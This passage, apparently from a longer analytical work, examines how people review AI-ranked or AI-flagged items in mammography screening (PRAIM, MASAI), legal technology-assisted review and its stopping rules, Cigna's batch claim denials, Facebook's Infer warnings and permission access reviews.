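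Measured savings also depend on how busy a department is. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied 11,252 chest scans for suspected lung clots at the University of Chicago, before and after the hospital installed triage software. For patients who had clots, the average time from scan to first report fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes during working hours. On nights and weekends it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. New scans of all kinds arrived every 2.2 minutes during working hours and every 3.2 minutes otherwise. The FDA's model had predicted savings of 29.6 and 2.1 minutes, close to the observed 22.2 and 2.8.

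The study compares two periods, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed. But a general speed-up would be expected to shorten report times at night too, and those hardly changed. The researchers also had to drop 5,327 scans that were recorded as completed after the report, probably because staff entered the scan times by hand.

Earlier studies of lung clots conflict. One found a significant saving of 12 minutes, while two others found savings of 7 and 8 minutes that could be due to chance. For clots found on scans taken for another reason, one hospital's median time fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148 minutes, but another hospital saw no significant change. The formula explains some of this variation, since software can save days only where a scan would otherwise wait for days.

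All these studies measure only how soon a radiologist reports on a scan, not whether she recognises more clots. In breast screening, detection matters more than speed. A few hours' delay makes little difference to a woman with a small tumour, but a missed tumour may go undetected until the next screening, which in England is three years later. Screening programmes have therefore used AI scores mainly to label scans or to decide how many people read them.

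### PRAIM: a "normal" tag and a safety net

The German PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), covered more than 460,000 women, 119 radiologists and 12 screening sites. The software tagged scans that it classified as clearly normal. For scans that it classified as clearly suspicious, a "safety net" prompted radiologists to look again before clearing them. The software gave no assessment of the remaining scans, where its confidence was lower.

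PRAIM compared double reading with and without AI, so radiologists still read the scans that the software tagged "normal". They may give those scans less attention, though. In the phishing trial, a wrong "not malicious" label was associated with many more misses, and a wrong "normal" tag could reassure a radiologist in the same way. The safety net can't correct a wrong "normal" tag, because it can only catch cancers that the software detected but the radiologist missed.

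Overall, radiologists using AI detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than without it, and recalled slightly fewer women, according to the summary in *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*. The detection rate without AI was therefore about 5.7 per 1,000. The AI group included 260,739 women and some 1,700 detected cancers, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

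Differences between the groups are a more serious possibility, because PRAIM did not assign women at random. If the AI group contained more women with cancer, radiologists would have found more cancers even if they caught the same share of them. Detection would also have been higher with AI if the more skilful radiologists used the software more often. Statistical adjustment can reduce the effect of such differences, but only for recorded factors.

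A detection rate also leaves out the cancers that everyone missed. Suppose the safety net caught ten cancers that readers would otherwise have missed, and the "normal" tag caused three new misses. The detection rate would show a net gain of seven, but not that a different use of the same software could have gained ten. Only later diagnoses or expert re-review of the tagged scans would reveal the three new misses.

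PRAIM was realistic in that it excluded no radiologists for lack of experience and included scans from five manufacturers' X-ray machines. But the vendor watched the predictions live and could update the software during the study, so the result describes a monitored system that changed over time.

### MASAI: one reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to an AI group or a control group. In the AI group, software scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan.

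The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If a woman normally gets two readings, that cut leaves an average of 1.12, so roughly one in eight women got a second reading. The score thus directed second readings to the part of the queue where cancer is most common. Chen and Howe had tried to replace the second reader with catch trials and got more false alarms. In MASAI, radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, according to epocrates.

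The main risk was that a lone radiologist would miss cancers in scans with low scores, where cancer is rare and the score is reassuring. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, tested for this by counting interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group (HealthDay, 2026). In the trial's analysis, the AI group's rate was non-inferior, meaning it was not worse by more than a preset margin.

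News reports turned this into a stronger claim. AusDoc reported in its headline that the AI cut interval cancers by 12%, while AuntMinnie's headline, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, gets the direction wrong, although the article describes the numbers as comparable. The rates correspond to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other. A difference of 11 could easily be chance, and the data are compatible with anything from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AusDoc also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of types other than luminal A, which is usually slow-growing, but that figure is based on even fewer women.

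The evidence for a higher catch rate is stronger. Screening caught 73.8% of the cancers found at screening or in the interval in the control group, and the AI group's rate was significantly higher (*p* = 0.031). The other results put the AI group's rate at about 80%. The control group's catch rate and its 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 imply that ordinary screening detected about 5.0 cancers per 1,000. Lund University reports that the AI group had 29% more detected cancers, which is about 6.4 per 1,000, alongside 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000.

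| Per 1,000 women | Two readers, no AI | AI score, one or two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening (estimated) | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Catch rate | 74% | 80% |

Most of this gain comes from the extra cancers detected. The AI group had about 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so roughly six in seven of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some of these would have grown, and those women presumably benefited from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. A catch rate based on interval cancers counts both kinds as successes, because it counts a cancer as missed only if it appears within about two years.

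The trial tested the scores, the split between single and double reading, and any other help the software gave radiologists together, as one package. Breaking down interval cancers by score would better show the queue's effect. If these cancers were more common among women with scores of 1 to 9 than among women in the control group whose scans would have scored the same, the lone readers would be missing cancers, even if extra cancers found at score 10 offset the misses in the total. This comparison would require the software to score the control group's scans too, without showing anyone the results.

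### Closing the low-risk scans

A programme could go further and leave the lowest-scoring scans unread. *Screening Mammography and Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, cites estimates that triage software could correctly identify 17% to 91% of normal mammograms, and that 45% to 53% of women are at low enough risk that they could safely skip a radiologist's review. The width of the first range suggests that the share identified depends heavily on the software and on how many cancers a programme will accept among the unread scans.

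Removing harmless scans also raises the prevalence of cancer in the rest, and if rarity causes misses, radiologists should then catch a larger share of the cancers that remain. This is the most attractive argument for a cut-off, because radiologists would read fewer scans and read them better. If 88 of 10,000 women have a detectable cancer, about the rate the English trial found, radiologists who read every scan and recognise 75% of the cancers catch 66. If the software closes half of the scans, including 4 with cancer, the radiologists see the other 84 cancers and, at the same 75%, catch 63. They would have to recognise almost 79% to catch 66 again.

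Prevalence rises by less than one percentage point, from 0.88% to 1.68%. At the rate in Caruso and colleagues' meta-analysis, that would shift the criterion by only about 0.04, although the effect may be steeper when targets are this rare. This estimate isn't conclusive, but it gives little reason to count on higher prevalence alone to raise recognition by four points. The hours saved are a more dependable benefit, if the programme uses them for second readings of doubtful scans, as MASAI did.

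Sorting the scans by score without closing any would change prevalence much more. Suppose the top tenth of scores contains three quarters of the cancers. An unsorted batch of 40 women has a cancer about one time in three. In a sorted worklist, a batch from the top tenth would contain two or three cancers, while only about one in ten of the remaining batches would contain any. A radiologist would probably recall women more readily at the top of the list and less readily below, possibly even if nobody told her about the scores.

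We can't predict the effect of sorting by AI risk score from the English trial, because its readers met cancers at about the same rate throughout a batch. A direct test could use the phishing trial's three groups (random order, sorted without scores, sorted with scores) and compare how often readers in each group caught the same low-scoring cancers. It would need either a very large number of women or known cancer cases added to the batches, few enough that cancer stays rare.

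## Legal document review: ranked queues and what lies below the cut-off

Lawyers have left low-ranked documents unread for more than a decade, a step that breast screening programmes are still considering for low-risk scans. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents on a topic. The search may cover a million emails, most of them irrelevant. The catch rate matters here too, because a party that misses a relevant document can lose the case or face a penalty from the court.

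Searchers can't judge by feel what share of the relevant documents they have found. In the 1980s Blair and Maron asked skilled paralegals to search a legal collection until they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. The paralegals stopped when they believed they had reached that level, but on average they had found 20%.

### A ranking that learns from its readers

In technology-assisted review, lawyers begin by labelling some documents relevant or irrelevant. A model learns which words and other features distinguish the two groups, then scores all the other documents. The lawyers read from the top of the ranking and label what they read. The model updates the ranking using the new labels, and the cycle repeats until the review meets a stopping rule, a test of whether the lawyers have probably found enough relevant documents. Nobody reads the remaining documents. Zhang's *Increasing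 the Efficiency of High-Recall Information Retrieval* reports that finding nearly all the relevant documents can still take thousands of human judgements.

Because the model learns from reviewers' verdicts, a lawyer who wrongly rejects one email also pushes similar emails down the ranking. The people who label documents are often stand-ins for a senior lawyer who knows the case. Roegiest, in *On Design and Evaluation of High-Recall Retrieval Systems for Electronic Discovery*, found that stand-ins trained models less well, apparently because they had a different idea of relevance, not because they were worse at recognising it. Broadening a stand-in's idea of relevance improved the results substantially.

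### Assisted review against full manual review

The main evidence for the method is a 2011 study by Grossman and Cormack. It used about 836,000 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and five mock requests for documents on different topics. A University of Waterloo team that included Cormack handled four requests with a learning system. H5, a company, handled the fifth with a large set of precise search rules. For comparison, law students or professional reviewers judged samples of about 7,000 documents without a ranking, and a senior lawyer ruled on disputed judgments.

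| Request | Manual catch rate | Assisted catch rate | Manual precision | Assisted precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 76% | 78% | 5% | 91% |
| Deals under a certain accounting rule | 80% | 67% | 27% | 88% |
| Financial forecasts | 25% | 87% | 13% | 69% |
| Destruction of documents | 37% | 76% | 26% | 84% |
| Football and gambling | 79% | 76% | 89% | 91% |
| Average | 59% | 77% | 32% | 85% |

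The assisted teams read an average of 1.9% of the collection for each request, and their precision was clearly better than that of manual review. The difference in average catch rate was not statistically significant, and all of it came from two requests on which the professional reviewers did badly. The safest conclusion is that assisted review found about as much as manual review with far less work.

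Grossman and Cormack chose the two of eleven teams they expected to do best, so the study shows what assisted review can achieve rather than what a typical law firm gets. The senior lawyer ruled only on verdicts that a team had appealed. If the reviewers and the team both misjudged a document, the error stayed in the answer key and made both look more accurate.

Most of the manual reviewers' misses were clear errors. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that reviewers had rejected on two of the topics, and judged that 65% were relevant under any reasonable reading, 31% were relevant if the instructions were read properly, and only 4% were debatable. For the request about destroying documents, a professional reviewer had rejected one in which an employee mentioned that he would be shredding until 11 a.m. Grossman and Cormack knew the senior lawyer's verdicts when they sorted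 the errors, which may have made the answers seem more obvious than they were.

Courts quickly accepted assisted review, with approvals in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia. In a 2012 opinion listed in Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations*, Judge Andrew Peck cited their study and wrote that the cost of a review should be proportionate to the value of the case. But according to *Vetting and Validation of AI Enabled Tools*, lawyers still disagreed in January 2021 about what made a process reasonable or a result acceptable, and no organisation certified the tools.

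Even if a large language model read every document, lawyers would still need statistical checks to find the relevant ones it missed, because people would see only some of the documents it rejected. An article in the National Law Review examines the suggestion that these models make such checks and elaborate review protocols unnecessary.

### How the surrounding documents change a verdict

Grossman and Cormack suspected that their manual reviewers would have done even worse on the whole collection, because relevant documents were rarer there than in the samples. They cited Wolfe's baggage experiments as evidence that people miss rare targets. However, the direct evidence on documents suggests the opposite.

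Roegiest and Cormack (2016), in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, had people judge the same documents within sets chosen by different methods. Some sets contained documents picked at random or because the model's scores for them were uncertain. Others contained the documents the model scored as most likely to be relevant, which is what a lawyer sees at the top of a ranked queue. People called the same documents relevant 54% of the time in the random or uncertain sets and 42% of the time in the high-scoring sets (*p* < 0.0002). They took about as long in either case, so haste probably doesn't explain the difference.

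These are not catch rates, because some of the documents were irrelevant. If half of the documents were relevant and discriminability were 2 in every set, the catch rate would fall from about 88% in the random or uncertain sets to 75% in the high-scoring ones, and the false-alarm rate would fall from 20% to 9%.

Smucker and Jethani (2010) had already found a shift in the same direction. In tightly controlled search tasks, people were more likely to call a document relevant if it appeared in a list with low precision than in one with high precision. Smucker and Jethani noted that this can reduce the measured benefit of a better search system, since people judge documents more strictly as the results improve.

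In a 2013 experiment by Scholer and colleagues, people who started with poor documents tended to give later ones higher scores. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) describes this finding, then examines the same effect in language models that judge documents in batches.

The three findings agree that a document looks more relevant among poor ones and less relevant among good ones. A fourth result is harder to interpret. Jethani (2011), in *Effect of Prevalence on Relevance Assessing Behaviour*, gave people sets in which 10%, 50% or 90% of the documents were relevant. They made the most mistakes at 90% and the fewest at 50%, though the difference between 10% and 50% was not significant. People may have become too strict at 90%. But if they generally miss relevant documents more often than they accept irrelevant ones, they will make more mistakes on a set with more relevant documents even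 if their standards stay the same.

The contrast with baggage screening probably comes from the kind of judgement involved. Relevance to a lawsuit is a matter of degree, and reviewers seldom get feedback, so they are more like Levari's volunteers than like people searching for a gun.

In a ranked review, reviewers may therefore reject borderline documents near the top because clearly relevant ones surround them. Those rejections then become training data for the model. Reviewers can also have the opposite bias and favour documents because they are ranked highly, which is why Sakai, Tao and colleagues (2023) suggest showing documents in random order. A lawyer who knows that the list runs from most to least relevant might make either mistake, and we can't tell from these experiments which is more common in practice.

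### Sampling the unread documents

Suppose that lawyers read 100,000 documents, find 18,000 relevant ones and leave 900,000 unread. To estimate how many they missed, they read a random sample of 1,500 from the unread part and find three relevant documents, or 0.2%. Lawyers call this share the elusion rate. It implies

missed documents ≈ 900,000 × 3/1,500 = 1,800

catch rate ≈ 18,000 / (18,000 + 1,800) ≈ 91%

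This estimate is imprecise because the sample contained only three relevant documents. The 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.04% to 0.58%, which means 370 to 5,250 missed documents and a catch rate of 77% to 98%. A sample ten times as large with the same share of relevant documents would narrow the range for the catch rate to 88% to 94%. Even if the original sample had contained no relevant documents, the lawyers could not have ruled out some 1,800 misses with 95% confidence.

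A poor review can also have a low elusion rate. If the lawyers had found 2,000 relevant documents instead of 18,000 and missed the same 1,800, their catch rate would have been 53%.

### When the reviewers' verdicts are wrong

The sample covers only unread documents, so it leaves out relevant ones that reviewers read and rejected. Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of the relevant documents they read and never accept an irrelevant one. If they found 18,000, the part they read held 22,500. They would overlook relevant documents in the sample at the same rate, so the unread part probably holds about 2,250 rather than 1,800. The true catch rate is then 18,000 out of 24,750, or 73%, while the estimate is 91%.

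The two errors cancel in the estimate, so it measures only the share of relevant documents that reviewers reached. The catch rate is that share multiplied by the proportion of those documents that reviewers recognise as relevant. If they recognised 59%, the average for manual reviewers in the Enron study, the catch rate would be 54%.

False alarms distort the estimate in the opposite direction. If reviewers wrongly accept 0.2% of irrelevant documents, they will mark about three documents in a sample of 1,500 as relevant even when none are. A senior lawyer can recheck those three in minutes, but rechecking the 1,497 rejected documents means reviewing the sample again.

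Reviewers also know where the sample came from. They expect to find nothing in it, and every document they reject raises their own side's estimated catch rate. An independent check would mix unread documents with ones that reviewers had already accepted or rejected, and give them all to someone who can't see which are which. This would test both whether the review reached the relevant documents and whether reviewers recognized them. Parties to lawsuits seldom make their checks this independent.

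### What retraining cannot correct

In document review, the model's score determines which documents a person reads. A firm that calculated the model's catch rate from those documents alone would overstate it, because the relevant documents ranked too low for anyone to read would be left out. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, which occurs when a test's result determines who gets the definitive examination. If only patients with a positive scan have a biopsy, the cancers that the scan missed are left out of the figures and its catch rate looks too high.

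The same gap affects what the model learns. In a price-fixing case, for example, most of the evidence might mention competitors and prices, while one sales team calls its secret meetings "book club". The model learns from the ordinary evidence and gives the book club emails low scores. Nobody reads them, so no label corrects the scores. Each round of training makes the model better at finding the kind of evidence it already recognises. When that runs out, the top of the ranking fills with irrelevant documents and the review appears complete. The same thing can happen with an unfamiliar kind of phishing if analysts close low-ranked emails unread.

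Random sampling offers some protection, but not much against missing a small group of documents. If there are 300 book club emails among the 900,000 unread documents, a sample of 1,500 has about a 61% chance of containing none. Missing all 300 would lower the catch rate by less than two percentage points, even though they could decide the case, because the catch rate counts every document equally.

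Choosing documents with uncertain scores won't catch errors that the model makes with high confidence. Somebody has to search in a way that doesn't depend on the scores, for instance by asking a former employee what the sales team called its meetings and searching for those names. The Waterloo team occasionally returned to keyword searches and used the results to correct or add to its labels.

### Deciding when to stop

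Lawyers usually aim for a target recall, the minimum share of relevant documents they want to find. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) distinguishes simple rules that look for a stopping point in the ranking from the more common rules that estimate how many relevant documents exist. A simple rule might end the review after several hundred irrelevant documents in a row, which would be too soon in the book club case.

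Other rules predict how many relevant documents remain by measuring how quickly they become less frequent down the ranking. Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2023), in *Combining Counting Processes and Classification Improves a Stopping Rule*, added a text classifier's predictions to such a rule and got consistently better results on several medical and legal collections. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, used estimation methods from survey research to build rules that were accurate for a range of recall targets and cut costs substantially. But these predictions depend on the underlying model, and a model that gives a whole group of relevant documents low scores will also leave them out of the estimated total.

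The same researchers have since addressed this problem in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021). They point out that most stopping rules lack valid statistical guarantees, which has discouraged lawyers from using them in some settings. Their own rules use a random sample from the collection. In a simple version, lawyers label the sample before the ranked review starts and set aside the relevant documents in it, say 30. They then review documents in ranked order and note when they reach each of the 30. To be 95% confident of having found 80% of all relevant documents, they must continue until they have reached 28 of the 30, or 93%. With 300 relevant documents in the sample, they could stop at about 252, or 84%.

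With the small sample, lawyers thus have to read well past their target. If 2% of the collection is relevant, finding 300 relevant documents for the sample instead of 30 means labelling about 13,500 more documents at the start. That is worth doing if getting from 84% to 93% in the ranked review would take more than 13,500 extra documents. This is why Lewis and colleagues find that a larger sample lowers the total cost in almost all of their scenarios. The guarantee still assumes correct labels. If reviewers reject every book club email in the sample, the review can miss all such emails and still satisfy the rule.

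### Medical abstracts and the value of one more document

Medical researchers face a similar task when they write a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question. A database search may return thousands of abstracts, of which only a few dozen matter. Ranking and stopping rules work as they do in a lawsuit, but the researchers want a reliable answer more than a complete collection.

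Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, therefore dropped the recall target. Their two rules monitor whether the studies found so far contain enough information for a decision. On a standard set of reviews of diagnostic tests, researchers using the rules would have had to read substantially fewer documents, and in most cases the conclusions were consistent with those from all the evidence.

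In some reviews, stopping early did lead to a different conclusion, and a doctor can't tell beforehand which ones. The unread studies also aren't a random sample, because a model tends to give low scores to studies with unusual wording or methods, and their results may be unusual too. If so, the evidence could look settled because the studies that would cast doubt on it are at the bottom of the ranking.

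*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) compares the expected benefit of reading more documents with the cost. In the simplest case, if a relevant document is worth 200 times the cost of reading one, reading on is worthwhile while at least one in 200 of the next documents is likely to be relevant. By this standard, the lawyers in the worked example were right to stop, because only about one in 500 unread documents was relevant. If a relevant document were worth 1,000 times the cost, they would have stopped too early.

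The paper tests three rules of this kind on systematic reviews and on searches for earlier inventions that could invalidate a patent. A single document may be enough to defeat a patent claim, after which finding more adds little. Under the costs and payoffs the paper assumed, the three rules generally gave a better balance of benefit and cost than rules with a recall target. A company reviewing its own documents for a lawsuit might set those payoffs very differently from its opponent, who is harmed by missed documents.

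Research on when to stop reviewing also tends to assume perfect reviewers. *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) describes a public test of systems meant to find as close to 100% of relevant documents as practicable. The test simulates review by giving the software a stored verdict on each document it chooses. It therefore leaves out the effect seen in Roegiest and Cormack's experiment, where people's verdicts changed with the order of the queue.

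Rules that end a review once there is enough evidence work well for questions that a few good documents can answer. They work much less well for a queue of threats, because each missed phishing email can do damage no matter how many similar ones the analysts have caught.

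## Bulk sign-off: insurance denials, code warnings and access reviews

With a bulk action, a person signs for every item on a list and may not have opened any of them. By contrast, when lawyers stop reviewing at a cut-off, nobody claims to have read the documents below it. Bulk sign-off changes how much time each item gets, what happens to an item that nobody examines, and whether a reviewer can notice one odd item among many ordinary ones. An analyst who closes a merged security incident may also be closing alerts they haven't opened, and a standing permission for a coding agent even covers commands that the agent hasn't written yet.

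### How Cigna denied claims in batches

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Company documents showed that its doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna keeps a list, called PXDX (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses. Software compares each claim with the list. If the diagnosis doesn't match the test or treatment, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, for denial. Former employees said medical directors signed these denials in batches without seeing the patients' records. According to a doctor who used to work there, signing a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

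A doctor could catch a wrong denial, where the software flags a claim that Cigna ought to pay, but only by opening the file. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic information such as race and gender. The average of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that nobody read the records, but a compulsory pause of 30 seconds per claim would not have helped, because doctors could still have looked only at the list.

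Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system automatically approves claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It called the description of doctors rejecting claims unexamined "incorrect", but declined to explain further or answer detailed questions about the numbers. It also pointed out that these reviews take place after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. That distinction is fair, but an unexpected bill still harms the patient.

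ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approves, so we can't calculate what share of all claims it denies. We don't need the number of approvals to judge whether doctors examined the denials.

### Paying unread or denying unread

Before PXDX, Cigna paid many cheap claims without review. Processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as the test being billed, so it was cheaper to pay. Batching made denials cheap too, so a claim that nobody read could now be denied instead of paid.

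In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. An internal presentation described the existing practice as "Pay for all conditions without review". Officials estimated that adding the test would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna added the test even though officials expected a "negative customer experience".

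Cigna also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. If handling an appeal costs $300, the expected cost is $15 per denial, far less than the $135 saved. The patient usually pays for a wrong denial, so the company has little financial reason to look for those errors, unlike wrong approvals, which it pays for itself. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny. He may be right about most of them, but reviewers can't tell which ones without reading the patient's record.

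### What appeals can show

ProPublica followed one patient, a physician, whose doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no previous deficiency, although the patient could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The case shows that the system could wrongly deny a claim. It also suggests that opening the file isn't enough to prevent this, because the second doctor cited the records and still got it wrong.

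We can't tell from appeals how common such mistakes are. Suppose patients appeal 5% of 300,000 denials and win half of the appeals. Cigna would know of 7,500 wrong denials, or 2.5% of the total. The true share could be close to 2.5% if nearly everyone with a good case appealed, or about half if the patients who didn't appeal had equally good cases.

People who appeal may have stronger cases, larger bills or more medical knowledge than those who don't. Many patients probably pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble of appealing, and former employees said Cigna knew this. A low appeal rate therefore doesn't prove that decisions are good, just as a low override rate doesn't prove it in a hospital.

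### The lawsuits in 2026

Cigna members Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley sued the company in federal court in California. Their complaint, according to The Hospitalist, accused Cigna of failing to conduct a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. By 2025 the case had six named plaintiffs, who say in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that Cigna's doctors used PXDX to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review".

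In March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed, citing Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits from all six plaintiffs, and the claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition from three of them, including Kisting-Leung. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims had broken federal benefits law.

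On August 12, 2026, the parties agreed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) to dismiss another plaintiff, which left two. A second *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed on August 24, shows that the case was still in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, some selected through technology-assisted review. The parties had also agreed to coordinate witness interviews with a second class action over PXDX in Connecticut. So more than three years after the first reports, the California court had not decided whether the batches were lawful.

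Maryland's insurance administration told ProPublica that a medical director who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. After the 2025 ruling, the insurance broker NFP reported in *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* that several state legislatures were considering laws on AI in coverage decisions. Because a doctor signed each of Cigna's denials, a law that requires only a human decision could leave the procedure as it is, but one that requires the doctor to read the patient's record would require a change.

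### Facebook: warnings in a list and warnings in a review

Facebook's experience with its bug-finding tool, Infer, shows how much the delivery of a warning can matter. Infer performs static analysis, which means it looks for bugs in code without running the program. At first, it checked the whole Android app once a night and listed possible bugs. The Infer team looked through the list and assigned 20 to 30 of them to the developers who seemed best able to fix them, but the developers fixed almost none.

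The team then had Infer check each code change when a developer submitted it for colleagues to review. Infer posted its warnings as comments on the change, and developers fixed more than 70% of them. Facebook put the figure at around 80% when it released the tool to the public. The first trial was small, but chance can't explain the difference. Even if developers had fixed 2 of 25 bugs on the list, the 95% confidence interval for the fix rate would reach only 26%.

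The fix rate differs from a catch rate because it can include harmless code that developers changed just to remove a warning. The team believed that fewer than 20% of warnings were false. If 20% were false, a 70% fix rate would mean developers fixed between 63% and 88% of the real bugs that Infer reported. These figures exclude bugs that Infer didn't detect.

Several explanations are possible, and they are not equally good:

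- List length explains little. The team assigned only 20 to 30 bugs in total, so no developer had a long list to clear.
- Distrust is also unlikely, since the analysis and its share of false warnings were the same both times.
- Timing and context fit well. Developers said that a warning about other code forces them to drop one problem and recall another. At code review, they already have the relevant code in mind.
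- Ownership fits too. A comment on a change usually reaches the person who caused the bug, while an old bug may belong to someone who has left the company.
- The bugs themselves differed. At code review, Infer normally reports only bugs that the change introduces. The nightly list covered existing code, and a developer may reasonably leave alone an old bug that has caused no visible trouble.

The comparison can't separate the effects of the last three, because the switch changed them all at once. The colleague reviewing the code could also see the comments, which may have made them harder to ignore.

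Another Facebook tool, Zoncolan, checks both new changes and existing code for security flaws. Security engineers work through the list of existing flaws as part of their job, and can filter it by project and type. In six months, Zoncolan's checks of new changes led to 211 fixes of severe flaws, and the list led to 122. A list can therefore work when somebody is responsible for it. But responsibility may not be the only reason this one worked, because security flaws are more serious than many of the bugs Infer finds.

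Developers don't always fix the errors they are warned about at code review. When Infer's code review warnings began to include errors that occur when several parts of a program run at once, developers fixed only about half of those errors.

Facebook could test the effect of timing alone by randomly choosing whether each new warning reaches the code's author during review or the next morning. The two groups would then have comparable bugs and authors, and would differ only in when the warnings arrived.

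### Who still needs access?

Employees accumulate permissions as they change jobs and projects, and each unneeded permission increases what an intruder can do with a stolen password. Many regulations therefore require companies to review permissions periodically. A manager gets a list of staff and what each can access, and decides which permissions to keep and which to revoke. The harmful items are the unneeded permissions, and the catch rate is the share that managers revoke.

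Groll (2025) presents data from a quarterly review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. Its 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make, or about 84 each. They kept 93.9% of the permissions, revoked 1.2% and left 4.8% undecided.

Ten specialists interviewed for a later study estimated that about 22.8% of permissions in medium-sized and large organisations are unneeded. If that were true of this company, its reviewers would have caught at most 5% of them. But the estimate is an opinion about organisations in general, and earlier quarterly reviews may have removed most of the excess. If only 1.2% of the permissions were unneeded, the reviewers could have caught them all. A record of mass approval could therefore mean either that managers approved carelessly or that they had little to revoke.

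Better software seems to speed up reviews more than it improves their accuracy. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, designed an interface called AuthzMap around what reviewers need to know, such as a person's job and the history of their access. They compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants. AuthzMap improved efficiency in five of seven tasks, but accuracy improved in one task and got worse in another, so there is no reason to expect from this study that reviewers would catch more overall. Faster reviews are still useful if companies spend the time saved on difficult cases.

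### What happens when the boxes are already ticked

Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, tested the default more directly. They asked 102 students to act as managers of an imaginary marketing department and review 160 permissions, half of them unneeded. A one-page description of each team's work contained enough information to decide every case. The software preselected "keep" on every row for one group, "revoke" for another, and nothing for the third. Everyone could change any row.

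The averages they report imply the following results:

| | Nothing preselected | "Keep" preselected | "Revoke" preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes for the whole list | 26 | 19 | 21 |
| Seconds per permission | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Unneeded permissions revoked (catch rate) | 75% | 74% | 80% |
| Needed permissions revoked (false-alarm rate) | 10% | 9% | 16% |

The groups differed significantly in total revocations (*p* = 0.039) but not in overall accuracy. Preselecting "revoke" led students to revoke more permissions, both needed and unneeded. In signal detection terms, it made their criterion more lenient, while their discriminability stayed at roughly 2 in all three groups. Baumer and colleagues write that the group with "revoke" preselected revoked fewer unneeded permissions than the group with no default, but their averages imply that it revoked more, about 64 compared with 60.

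The default had a much smaller effect than the wrong "not malicious" labels in the phishing trial, possibly because it was the same on every row. Each phishing label was presented as a judgment about one email, whereas identical ticks contain no information about any particular row and give a careful reviewer no reason to defer to them. If software chose the default separately for each permission, people might follow it more often, including when it was wrong.

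One student accepted everything and another rejected everything, each confirming the default. Nobody in the group without defaults accepted or rejected everything, but two people are too few to show that the default caused this. The student who accepted everything caught none of the 80 unneeded permissions, which hardly shows in the average for 34 people. Six students who finished within six minutes were also much less accurate than the rest, although time and accuracy were not correlated overall. A company could recheck very fast reviews, but slow ones aren't necessarily good.

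Baumer and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers how well they think they did, because the students' estimates matched their accuracy fairly well. This advice is risky for a real company, since the paralegals in Blair and Maron's study greatly overestimated how much they had found, and a manager facing an audit has a reason to sound confident.

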